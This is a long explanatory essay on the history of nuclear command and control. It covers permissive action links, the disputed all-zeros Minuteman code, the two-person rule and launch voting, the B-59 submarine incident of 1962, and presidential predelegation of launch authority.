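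In 1974 Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their territory, came close to war over Cyprus. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. The committee had worried about this danger in 1960. The military took another two years to finish fitting PALs to its tactical weapons. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap for certain bombs.

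Bombers in the United States had a different arrangement. Blair writes that bombs in storage had active PALs, which would have protected them from a thief. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they set the PALs to zero and relied instead on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay.

The Navy kept PALs off its weapons at sea for decades. Enemies and thieves had little chance of capturing a weapon aboard an American warship, and no foreign troops had custody of one. Submarines were also hard to reach by radio, so a crew that needed an outside code might never receive it. When the Navy brought some weapons ashore, such as nuclear depth charges, it activated their PALs.

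These reasons addressed the risk of theft well but the risk of a disobedient crew poorly, since the crew already had the weapons and everything needed to fire them. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required many crew members to take part in a launch.

In the 1990s the Navy added an outside control to its missile submarines. The crew now receives the combination to the safe holding the fire-control key only with the launch order. Because the lock is on the submarine's launch system rather than inside each warhead, it restrains the crew but would not protect a warhead removed from its missile.

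An outside code can also help against a forged order. According to Blair, a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over a radio station that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. With the newer control, a forger would need the correct combination as well as the transmitter.

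### Were the missile codes set to eight zeros?

The most famous story about these locks concerns the Minuteman, the main American ICBM from the 1960s onward. Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to 00000000 so that the locks could not delay a wartime launch. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, and he wrote that crews had to follow a checklist that included making sure nobody had accidentally dialed in any other digits.

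Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, told Blair that he had personally seen to the installation of the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, he replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

The Air Force rejected the story in a 2014 document for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Enabling a missile means unlocking it so that it will accept a launch command. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force added that crews needed codes not stored in their launch centers.

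Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual shows a panel with eight code wheels and gives 00000000 as their setting "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the wheels. The launch checklist has no step for entering a new code first. In the 1978 manual, the normal setting is different and the crew must insert an unlock code before turning the switch.

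Strategic Air Command replaced the panels in 1977, between the dates of those two manuals. Blair quotes its official history for that year, which describes the purpose as ending each launch center's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

This is strong evidence for Blair's main claim, that Minuteman crews before 1977 did not need a secret code from outside to unlock their missiles. The official history would make little sense unless the code was already in the launch centers. The evidence that the code was set to zeros is also good, though it depends partly on Blair and other former officers remembering that the setting stayed the same during the launch procedure.

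The Air Force's denial might be true in a narrow sense, because no crew has ever enabled a Minuteman for a nuclear attack. The denial also describes codes held outside the launch centers, which fits the period after 1977. Neither point contradicts Blair's account of the earlier system.

Blair's account of the motive is less certain. He presents the zeros as a deliberate way around locks that McNamara had ordered, but the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on PALs for the missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. The manuals show how the later panel worked, but not who chose the zeros or why. McNamara was also recalling events from about forty years earlier.

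With the code set to zeros, officers who decided to launch without an order would not have needed a code from anyone else. The crew still had to turn its launch keys, so the common description of the zeros as the "nuclear launch code" makes the story sound worse than it was.

Blair had campaigned for working locks after leaving the Air Force in 1974, mainly warning that terrorists might seize a launch center. The official history instead attributes the change to Strategic Air Command's wish to save money by employing fewer missile crews. The remaining officers would have to work more often, so the command planned to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty. Blair says that crews had been doing this for years, in violation of the rules. To allow it officially, the command needed a new way to stop the officer who was awake from launching the missiles, so it moved the code out of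 the launch center.

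## The two-person rule and launch by vote

Before Strategic Air Command moved the unlock code out of the launch centers, one of its main protections against a rogue missile officer was the second officer on duty. The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts. The Air Force calls this the "two-person concept" and the places where it applies "no-lone zones".

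The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong or unauthorized step promptly. An electrician without nuclear training does not count as a second person and must be escorted by a qualified two-person team. A guard at the entrance can't form a team with someone inside. A violation occurs if a person alone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they do nothing.

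The Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it did in 2013. Under that year's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*, the rule was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" do anything incorrect or unauthorized to a weapon, whereas under the 2020 instruction it is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts.

Under the two-person rule, the second person must notice a wrong act and step in. People often confuse the rule with split knowledge and consent, which only require the second person to withhold something. Split knowledge divides a secret between people, as with some PAL codes. For example, when a maintenance team secures a launch center door with two combination locks, no member may know both combinations. Consent gives each person a control that the action needs, such as a key, so that either can refuse. Missile crews work under all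 three arrangements.

### What a Minuteman crew does

Cowboy State Daily's *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (2025) reports from a visit in Wyoming that two officers still staff each launch center around the clock, in capsules 60 to 100 feet underground. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, each officer put a personal padlock on the metal box that held the launch keys at the start of a shift, so neither could reach the keys without the other.

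The launch sequence runs as follows:

1. An alarm sounds and a coded message arrives.
2. The officers open a safe with two locks, each of which only one of them can open. They take out a sealed authenticator, a card with a verification code, and compare it with the message. Both must agree that the order is genuine.
3. They enable the missiles with the unlock code from the message. An Air Force codes officer quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, compares this to cocking a pistol.
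4. They take out the launch keys, strap themselves into their chairs, read the countdown codes aloud to each other and turn their keys in unison.

At Delta One, a former launch center described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Wiese describes a key and three "cooperative launch switches" that the crew has to turn simultaneously, which one officer cannot do with two hands.

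The officers watch each other less closely than the term "two-person rule" suggests. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) still let one officer sleep while the other is on watch. Both must be awake when the authenticator container is open, someone has inserted code values, the blast door is unsecured, or almost any visitor is in the capsule.

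### How launch centers vote

A launch normally needs votes from two crews, or from one crew and an airborne command post. Each vote can go to any number of missiles in the squadron, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*.

The other centers can also block a launch by sending an "inhibit" command. Under U.S. Air Force safety rules, at least two centers in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each silo and inhibit a launch from it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command to enable or launch a missile must start blocking it immediately.

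Wiese reports that several launch centers together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch, so a single rebellious or confused crew can neither start a launch nor veto a valid order.

| What the launch centers do | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Two centers vote to launch | The missiles launch |
| One votes and another blocks it in time | No launch |
| Several vote and one tries to block them | The votes prevail |
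| One votes and nobody blocks it | The vote takes effect when a timer runs out |

The last row appears to contradict the codes officer, who told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves". The safety rules set a minimum of 30 minutes for a "one-vote timer", to give the other centers time to recognize a single launch command and inhibit it. They would not need that time unless a lone vote could eventually launch the missile. The officer's statement is therefore true as long as another center is working and paying attention.

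In peacetime, any of the four other centers would have half an hour to block a rogue crew's launch. If an attack destroyed those four centers, the surviving crew could still carry out a valid order once the half hour had passed. That delay is too long for launching before enemy warheads arrive, since an ICBM takes about half an hour to reach its target, but a lone surviving crew would be retaliating after the attack anyway.

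A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose each of a squadron's five centers independently has a 30% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least two survive is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 47%. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If every launch needed two votes from the ground, the squadron would be unable to respond in more than half of such attacks. With the timer, it would be unable to respond in about a sixth of them. (The 30% is illustrative.)

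The timer also creates a danger in peacetime. If equipment failures left only one center able to monitor and block a silo, nobody could stop that center's crew from launching. To prevent this, the Air Force requires the crew to clear the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code for blocking. Both officers must also stay awake. If these conditions aren't met, maintenance teams must lock the affected missiles in a safe position.

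When forces are at an advanced state of readiness, the lone center may keep its launch codes. The Air Force then has to put a second crew into the same capsule as soon as it can. At least two of the four officers must be awake, and both crews have to authenticate an order before anyone acts. The second crew substitutes for the missing center, but it is a much less independent check because all four officers share one room and the same equipment. The Air Force had already improvised in October 1962, when its first Minutemen lacked a second center.

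Aircraft provide a further backup for "always". The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* cites a report that crews must answer a prompt from the missile system every six hours. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from an aircraft. Failing to answer does not itself launch the missiles, and the safety rules forbid crews to enable aircraft commands this way without authorization.

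These procedures depend on communication between the centers and the silos. On October 23, 2010, a glitch at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming cut off 50 Minuteman missiles, a whole squadron, for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010). During that time only an airborne command post could control them, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), and intrusion alarms were offline. Officials emphasized that the president could still have launched the missiles. But crews who can't communicate with a silo can't block a launch from it either, so the fault weakened "never" as well as "always". Current rules require a two-person security team at any armed silo whose status the crews can't monitor, which for a whole squadron would mean at least 100 guards.

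### Screening the people

A second person adds more protection if both people are reliable. The Personnel Reliability Program, which recent Air Force instructions call the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, screens everyone who has access to nuclear weapons. It evaluates their mental and physical fitness, trustworthiness and conduct for as long as they hold the job. Trouble at work or at home can lead to temporary or permanent suspension. The Pentagon does not treat suspension as a punishment, which gives people somewhat less reason to hide a problem.

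According to Wiese, the program is meant to remove people who might launch without an order or fail to turn their keys when ordered. It therefore aims to lower both error rates in the earlier calculation, which adding another person to a crew can't do. But an officer who would hesitate over a strange but properly coded order may look to a screener much like one who would fail to carry out a legitimate order. Removing both makes crews more dependable but less likely to catch a mistake made higher in the chain of command.

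The public record of discipline is not reassuring, though it is hard to turn into a failure rate. Blair cites an Air Force list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable "Dull Sword" incidents involving its nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. The total is a poor measure of how crews behave because it includes broken equipment as well as security lapses and breaches of safety rules. Some of the violations, however, were intentional.

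Cheating by launch officers is more direct evidence. In January 2014, reports emerged that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to the proficiency tests they took three times a month. The Air Force fired the officers who had cheated and put a new general in charge of its three missile bases. The cheating may have started earlier and been more widespread. *Are We on the Verge of a Nuclear Breakdown*, an article reposted by ZNetwork, describes an officer who arrived at F.E. Warren in 2006 still following the Air Force Academy's rule against cheating, and says missile duty trained him to abandon it.

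Launch officers must be certified under the reliability program, so the officers who cheated had been cleared by it. They had also covered for one another, and the two-person rule depends on colleagues not doing that. Still, sharing test answers is very different from launching a missile without orders, and nobody has shown that these officers would have done so.

### Trust, coercion and false orders

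Crews slept on duty for years before the Air Force allowed it. Each time, one officer broke the rule and the other, the only witness, let it happen. Two people who spend their shifts alone together underground can come to trust each other too much, and then the second person adds little protection.

The Air Force tries to counter this by bringing in people from outside the pair. A two-person team inspects the tamper seals on launch equipment at every crew change. Before simulated launch tests, people who did not prepare the silo have to check the work of those who did. The vote from a second center also helps, because a friendship inside one capsule doesn't extend to the crew of another.

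A conspiracy could still include several people. The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) requires studies of how "an agent or agents", with or without authorized access, might get around the safeguards. People who have read those studies may not serve on two-person teams with access to a weapon. The Air Force accepts that removing a threat completely is "rarely feasible or economically reasonable".

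An officer with a gun might force a colleague to turn a key, but would have trouble coercing anyone outside the crew. In peacetime the pair would still lack the unlock code, and the other launch centers could block their vote. An officer might also use a gun to force a reluctant colleague to obey a valid order. Voting makes that mostly unnecessary, since two other crews can launch the same missiles.

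The two-person rule mainly defends against unauthorized use, and it is strongest against one person acting alone. It also prevents some accidental use, because a second trained person can catch a mishandled part or a skipped step, but it can do little about lightning or a bomber crash.

The two-person rule offers almost no protection against mistaken authorized use, because both officers check only whether an order is genuine, not whether the reason for it is true. In *Primed and ready* (2007), Blair lists the false alarm of November 9, 1979, when a technician loaded a simulated Soviet attack into NORAD's computers without marking it as a simulation, and for six minutes officers feared the attack was real. If the president had ordered retaliation, the order would have been genuine, and the officers would have approved it no matter how many were required to check it.

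Individual refusals would be unlikely to stop such an order. A squadron has five launch centers and needs only two votes to launch, so four crews would have to refuse before the launch was even delayed. Crews also don't expect to debate an order. One missile officer told the U.S. Department of Defense that the crew's response would be, "We've got the message. We're authenticating. We're good."

The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who can order a launch without a second person's agreement. Major Harold Hering once asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

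## Multi-person consent in the Cuban Missile Crisis

The best-known story of one officer stopping another from using a nuclear weapon comes from the Soviet submarine B-59. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the submarine in the Atlantic southwest of Bermuda. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, talked him out of it. The news report *Soviets Close to Using A-Bomb in 1962 Crisis* quotes Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, as saying in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world".

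Accounts conflict about what Arkhipov did, and nobody has published a rule that required his agreement, although in the popular version of the story three officers had to agree and he refused.

### The hunt for B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia on October 1 for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) gives the nuclear torpedo a yield of 15 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb, and a range of 19 kilometers. A special officer traveled with each nuclear torpedo. The Americans did not know the submarines carried these weapons.

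When President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on October 22, the US Navy had no agreed way to tell a submerged submarine to identify itself, so it invented one. Ships would drop four or five small explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them was supposed to surface and head east. Washington sent this procedure to the Soviet government. Drent writes that Moscow broadcast it and that Savitsky received it, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never got the message.

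An American patrol aircraft spotted the submarine B-59 on October 25. By the afternoon of October 27, aircraft and three destroyers had found it underwater and were dropping charges. John Peterson, who served on one of the destroyers, later said that the sailors disliked using such feeble explosives. Blanton recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that they put grenades inside cardboard toilet-paper tubes. The cardboard held the pin in place until the tube fell apart deep underwater, so the grenade went off close to the submarine.

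In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on the submarine, compared the noise to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were nearly flat and only the emergency lights worked. Most compartments were at 45–50°C, the carbon dioxide was close to a deadly level, and men on duty were fainting one after another. Savitsky could not reach the general staff in Moscow. The crews learned about the crisis mainly from snatches of American public radio.

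### Conflicting accounts of the order

Orlov says the captain's outburst happened while the submarine was underwater. After an explosion stronger than the rest, Savitsky summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. He shouted that war might already have started and that they would "blast them now". He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't describe a vote or a refusal, and he gives Savitsky some of the credit for controlling his own anger. A 2002 press report, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, gives Arkhipov a larger part. In that version, he told Savitsky that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, had not been met.

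Arkhipov's only known public account begins after B-59 had surfaced that night among the American ships. Arkhipov (1997), in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters overhead with searchlights on and cannons firing. The light dazzled Savitsky too badly for him to give orders. When he could see again, "it became clear" that the aircraft were firing past the submarine. Arkhipov said only that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and then assumed he was at war. He did not mention an order to ready the nuclear torpedo, or anything he had done himself. He had reason to play the incident down, since he regarded the 1995 newspaper article that first revealed it as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

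Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the four submarines, gave a third version in a 2012 interview. He said that Savitsky mistook the aircraft for an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. But a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the conning tower, the raised structure where the officers stood. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not on B-59, so he must have heard this from someone else.

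Recollections by two more of B-59's officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, could reconcile Orlov's account with Ketov's. According to Peace News, the historian Serhii Plokhy draws on them to say that Savitsky gave the order twice, once underwater and again on the surface. However, neither man witnessed the exchange on the conning tower.

American records confirm that B-59 surfaced that evening, but they raise doubts about the gunfire. Drent rejects the claim that the carrier's Tracker aircraft strafed the submarine's wake, because Trackers carried no machine guns. Gary Slaughter, a signaler on the destroyer Cony, remembered a different type of aircraft dropping incendiary devices to trigger its cameras. These flashes may have looked like an attack to men who had just come up from a dark submarine. Slaughter's captain had him signal an apology by flashing light, which could be the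 message Arkhipov noticed.

Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo readied at least once, since several men who served on B-59 remembered it. But they were speaking decades later, and veterans who meet at reunions and conferences can come to share a story. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention the incident, but this is only weak evidence against it, because they had strong reason to hide it from their superiors. The historian Sergey Radchenko hoped that documents Russia declassified in 2022 would settle the matter, but he told an interviewer in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024) that they contained nothing about it. He finds the evidence for Arkhipov's role unconvincing.

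### Was Arkhipov's consent required?

In a newspaper article on the National Security Archive's website, Svetlana Savranskaya, the historian who interviewed Ketov, says that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. According to The National Interest's *This One Soviet Submarine Nearly Started World War III* (2020), however, agreement between the captain and the political officer was normally enough, Maslennikov had agreed, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board.

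None of these accounts cites a document. Orlov mentions no such rule, and neither does the Archive's 2022 comparison of the evidence. In his talk, Arkhipov quoted the captain's battle instructions, which allowed conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief or if someone attacked the submarine. He described no requirement for a second or third officer to agree.

The basic rule for using the nuclear torpedo is uncertain. Drent compares two books based on interviews with the submariners, one by Aleksandr Mozgovoi and one by Peter Huchthausen, and finds that their accounts differ. Veterans and the National Security Archive have given other versions.

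| When a captain could fire the nuclear torpedo | Source of this version | Would it have covered Savitsky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only on a special order from the defense minister | Mozgovoi | No |
| If the Americans attacked and holed the hull | Oral instructions, according to the National Security Archive | No, because the hull was intact |
| If the Americans attacked the submarine underwater or after forcing it to surface | Dialogue that Huchthausen imagined | Yes, if he took the charges or gunfire for an attack |
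| If war broke out | Blanton | Yes, if he believed it had |

Firing would have been unauthorized use under the first two versions, but closer to mistaken authorized use under the last two, since Savitsky would have been acting with permission he already had but on a false belief about what was happening. Drent considers Huchthausen's version less credible, partly because a captain in the same book later opens his sealed instructions and finds the rule that Mozgovoi reports.

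The available evidence suggests that Arkhipov had a say because he happened to be aboard B-59, rather than because a formal rule required three officers to agree. The brigade had distributed its staff officers among the four submarines for the voyage, which is enough to explain his presence. Soviet procedures from this period are still poorly documented, though, and a written rule may yet turn up.

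If there was a three-officer rule, B-59 is a case of multi-person consent barely working. If Maslennikov did agree to fire, a two-person rule would have failed, and the outcome depended on the third officer, Arkhipov. None of the accounts describes Arkhipov holding a key or code, so the rule would have worked only because Savitsky chose to obey it.

If no rule required other officers' consent, the incident shows the influence of rank more than the value of a consent rule. Savitsky listened to a man of his own rank who held a senior post in the brigade, but he might have ignored one of his own lieutenants. A navy that wanted to rely on this influence would have to put such an officer on every submarine with nuclear weapons and give him a veto, which he could also use to block a valid order.

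In Ketov's version, Arkhipov could see something that Savitsky had missed, and a blocked stairway gave him time to mention it. This hardly involves consent, since Arkhipov did not outvote anyone. An extra officer down in the control room would have known no more than the captain did, and might have urged him to attack. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a news report from the 2002 conference, describes officers on B-59 screaming at Savitsky to sink the American ship.

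### Other weapons in the same crisis

On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. They carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which was routine at that level of alert, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered them up without knowing this. The fighters were single-seat F-102s, so nobody else was on board to object if a pilot decided to fire.

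Two Soviet generals agreed to shoot down another U-2, this one over Cuba, and gave the order without asking Moscow. The Joint Chiefs assumed that the Soviet leadership had escalated on purpose. The weapon was conventional, but the episode is a useful counterexample to B-59 because the second general did not restrain the first. Both had the same mission and faced the same threat of invasion.

The Soviet force in Cuba also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, according to the National Security Archive (2013): 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. As far as anyone knows, the longer-range missiles needed codes from Moscow, but local commanders could physically fire the tactical weapons. A draft order of September 8, which the defense minister never signed, would have authorized them to do so against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow. General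 Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, later said that commanders had received the same permission orally.

The Archive concludes that these weapons would almost certainly have been used against an American landing. Radchenko is more cautious, writing in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Soviet commander, Issa Pliyev, probably had no advance permission, and that an unsigned draft is weak evidence of what Pliyev would have done. On October 22 Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to fight off an invasion without nuclear weapons, and on October 27 it explicitly banned their use without its approval. These telegrams removed any authority he might have had, but his troops were still able to fire the weapons.

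Kennedy had a similar worry about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, so he ordered their American custodians to destroy them if anyone tried an unauthorized launch. White House recordings from October 22 show Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, telling him that instructions against an unauthorized launch had already gone out. Kennedy wanted them sent again. The order went further than a consent rule, under which the custodians would only have withheld their agreement, but it still depended on their being willing and able to act in time.

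During the crisis, the Air Force weakened a consent rule at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana because it wanted its first Minuteman missiles available in case of war. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) how it rushed them into service. A launch was supposed to need votes from two launch centers, but only one was ready, so officers and contractors rigged the system to work without the other. One of the officers told Sagan that he could have launched a missile on his own. The change removed the second vote when a frightened or overconfident officer was most dangerous.

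A disputed story from Okinawa would, if true, be better evidence for consent than B-59. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the recollections of John Bordne, who had served with a nuclear cruise missile crew there. He said the crew received a correctly coded launch order on October 28, 1962. By his account, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because the alert level was too low for a launch and some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett questioned the order, and headquarters canceled it. But Bassett had died by the time the story came out, other veterans of the unit told *Stars and Stripes* that it never happened, and no known document supports it.

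### How much one case can prove

Suppose that a second person stops a wrongful launch with probability q, and that B-59 counts as one success. Someone who initially treated every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now estimate it at two-thirds, but would still see a 5% chance that it is below about 22%. B-59 may not be a full success, because Savitsky might have calmed down by himself.

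Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If a second person had failed to stop a launch and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no historians to record it. Let q be the probability that a second person stops a launch, and s the probability that a record of a failure would survive. The chance that a recorded case is a success is then q / (q + s(1 − q)). The table shows how much more likely a recorded success is if second people are very reliable (q = 0.9) than if they succeed only half the time (q = 0.5).

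| Chance that a failure would leave a record (s) | Likelihood of a recorded success: q = 0.9 compared with q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 0% | The same |

The true value of s is probably well above zero, because a torpedo fired at American ships might have led to a limited exchange or to none, and in either case people would know about it today. Radchenko cites another historian's judgment that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, argues that luck did more than anything else to prevent a nuclear war in 1962. Their disagreement is partly about how many more things had to go wrong after Savitsky's outburst. Radchenko also doubts that anyone can assign a probability to an event that never took place.

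No country is known to have suffered an unauthorized nuclear launch since the crisis. That is better evidence than a single rescue, but it reflects locks, codes, screening and discipline as well as consent, and may partly reflect how few people ever tried. Judging consent alone would require counting the times the second person went along with a breach, including the cases of American missile officers who let their partners sleep on duty against the rules. Such cases rarely become famous because usually nothing happens afterward.

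The decision aboard B-59 also differed from the one American missile crews face. Savitsky had received no order to fire, and his colleagues had to judge for themselves whether a war had begun. Minuteman officers check only that an order is genuine, so even the popular version of the B-59 story is little evidence of whether they would stop a mistaken one.

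## Presidential authority and predelegation

Missile crews can only check that an order is genuine, so it matters who can give one. In the United States, the president holds that power, known as "sole authority". It began in August 1945 as a way to stop the atomic bombing of Japan. During the Cold War, presidents secretly gave some senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons without a new order.

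### From civilian custody to military hands

Harry Truman approved the use of the atomic bomb in general terms, but he did not issue the order that sent it to Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted that order, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved it. The order also directed the air commander to drop further bombs "as soon as made ready". Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference" (quoted in Knight-Boyle).

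On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed. Only the president could direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for military custody. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. That September the National Security Council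 adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the president.

Civilian custody did little to reduce military readiness in 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs and Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 the command planned to do so in two hours, and a separate civilian custodian had become a serious obstacle.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons began to erode during the Korean War. According to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons 2025), Truman placed nine complete bombs in Air Force custody on Okinawa in April 1951. He also gave General Matthew Ridgway, the commander in Korea, "qualified authority" to use nuclear weapons, though Ridgway never used them. The military took over most of the stockpile during the 1950s, and sealed-pit weapons left civilians no separate nuclear core to withhold. These changes gave the armed forces the physical ability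 to use nuclear weapons, though the president kept the authority to order their use.

Presidents also refused to share the decision with allies. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for a written promise of consultation before any nuclear use. Truman would say only that he hoped to keep Attlee informed. In a 1958 agreement, Dwight Eisenhower went further and promised to consult Britain, but only as far as circumstances allowed.

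### Eisenhower's advance permission

In February 1956 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon at hand. The United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order to its forces. Later that year Eisenhower authorized air defense units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and on May 22, 1957, he signed a broader authorization.

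The instructions based on it applied "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a lawful stand-in. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that could justify a nuclear response:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
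- an attack by missiles or aircraft on a major American force
- a major Soviet or Chinese assault on foreign territory where major American forces were stationed
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

The permission did not cover minor clashes, and it lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. But for forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

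Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A president who regained contact could therefore still have stopped the aircraft, but not missiles already in flight.

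Eisenhower edited the instructions himself over many months. In June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that the instructions would leak anyway, and that allies would then demand restrictions or expel American forces.

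Some commanders were less cautious than Eisenhower. Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command until 1957, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes on the ground. Eisenhower's instructions required an actual attack, so such a strike would have been unauthorized. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed his authority to subordinates. Felt's headquarters lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day, and his subordinates often lost contact with him. If Ellsberg was right, local commanders received the kind of authority Eisenhower had wanted to keep from them.

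John F. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's predelegation instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. His adviser McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". By January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had concluded that predelegation was against the country's interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), McNamara recommended an updated version of the instructions to Lyndon Johnson. Johnson approved it, understanding it to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

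### The 1968 changes and the gaps in the record

By 1964 the instructions were code-named "Furtherance". In October 1968 Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, asked Johnson to change them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record his three proposals.

| Subject | Old instructions | New instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to an attack if the president was dead or missing | Full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China | Response against one country, which could be limited |
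| Response to a conventional attack | Nuclear | Conventional |
| Format | One document | Two documents |

Under the old instructions, a small or accidental Soviet attack that killed the president could have led the United States to destroy China, which had played no part in the attack. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

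Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, calls the old response "automatic". Commanders, not a machine, would have launched it under standing orders, and it is unclear how much discretion they had. The new instructions narrowed what commanders could do but left them with advance authority. The instructions also specified who would inherit a commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable.

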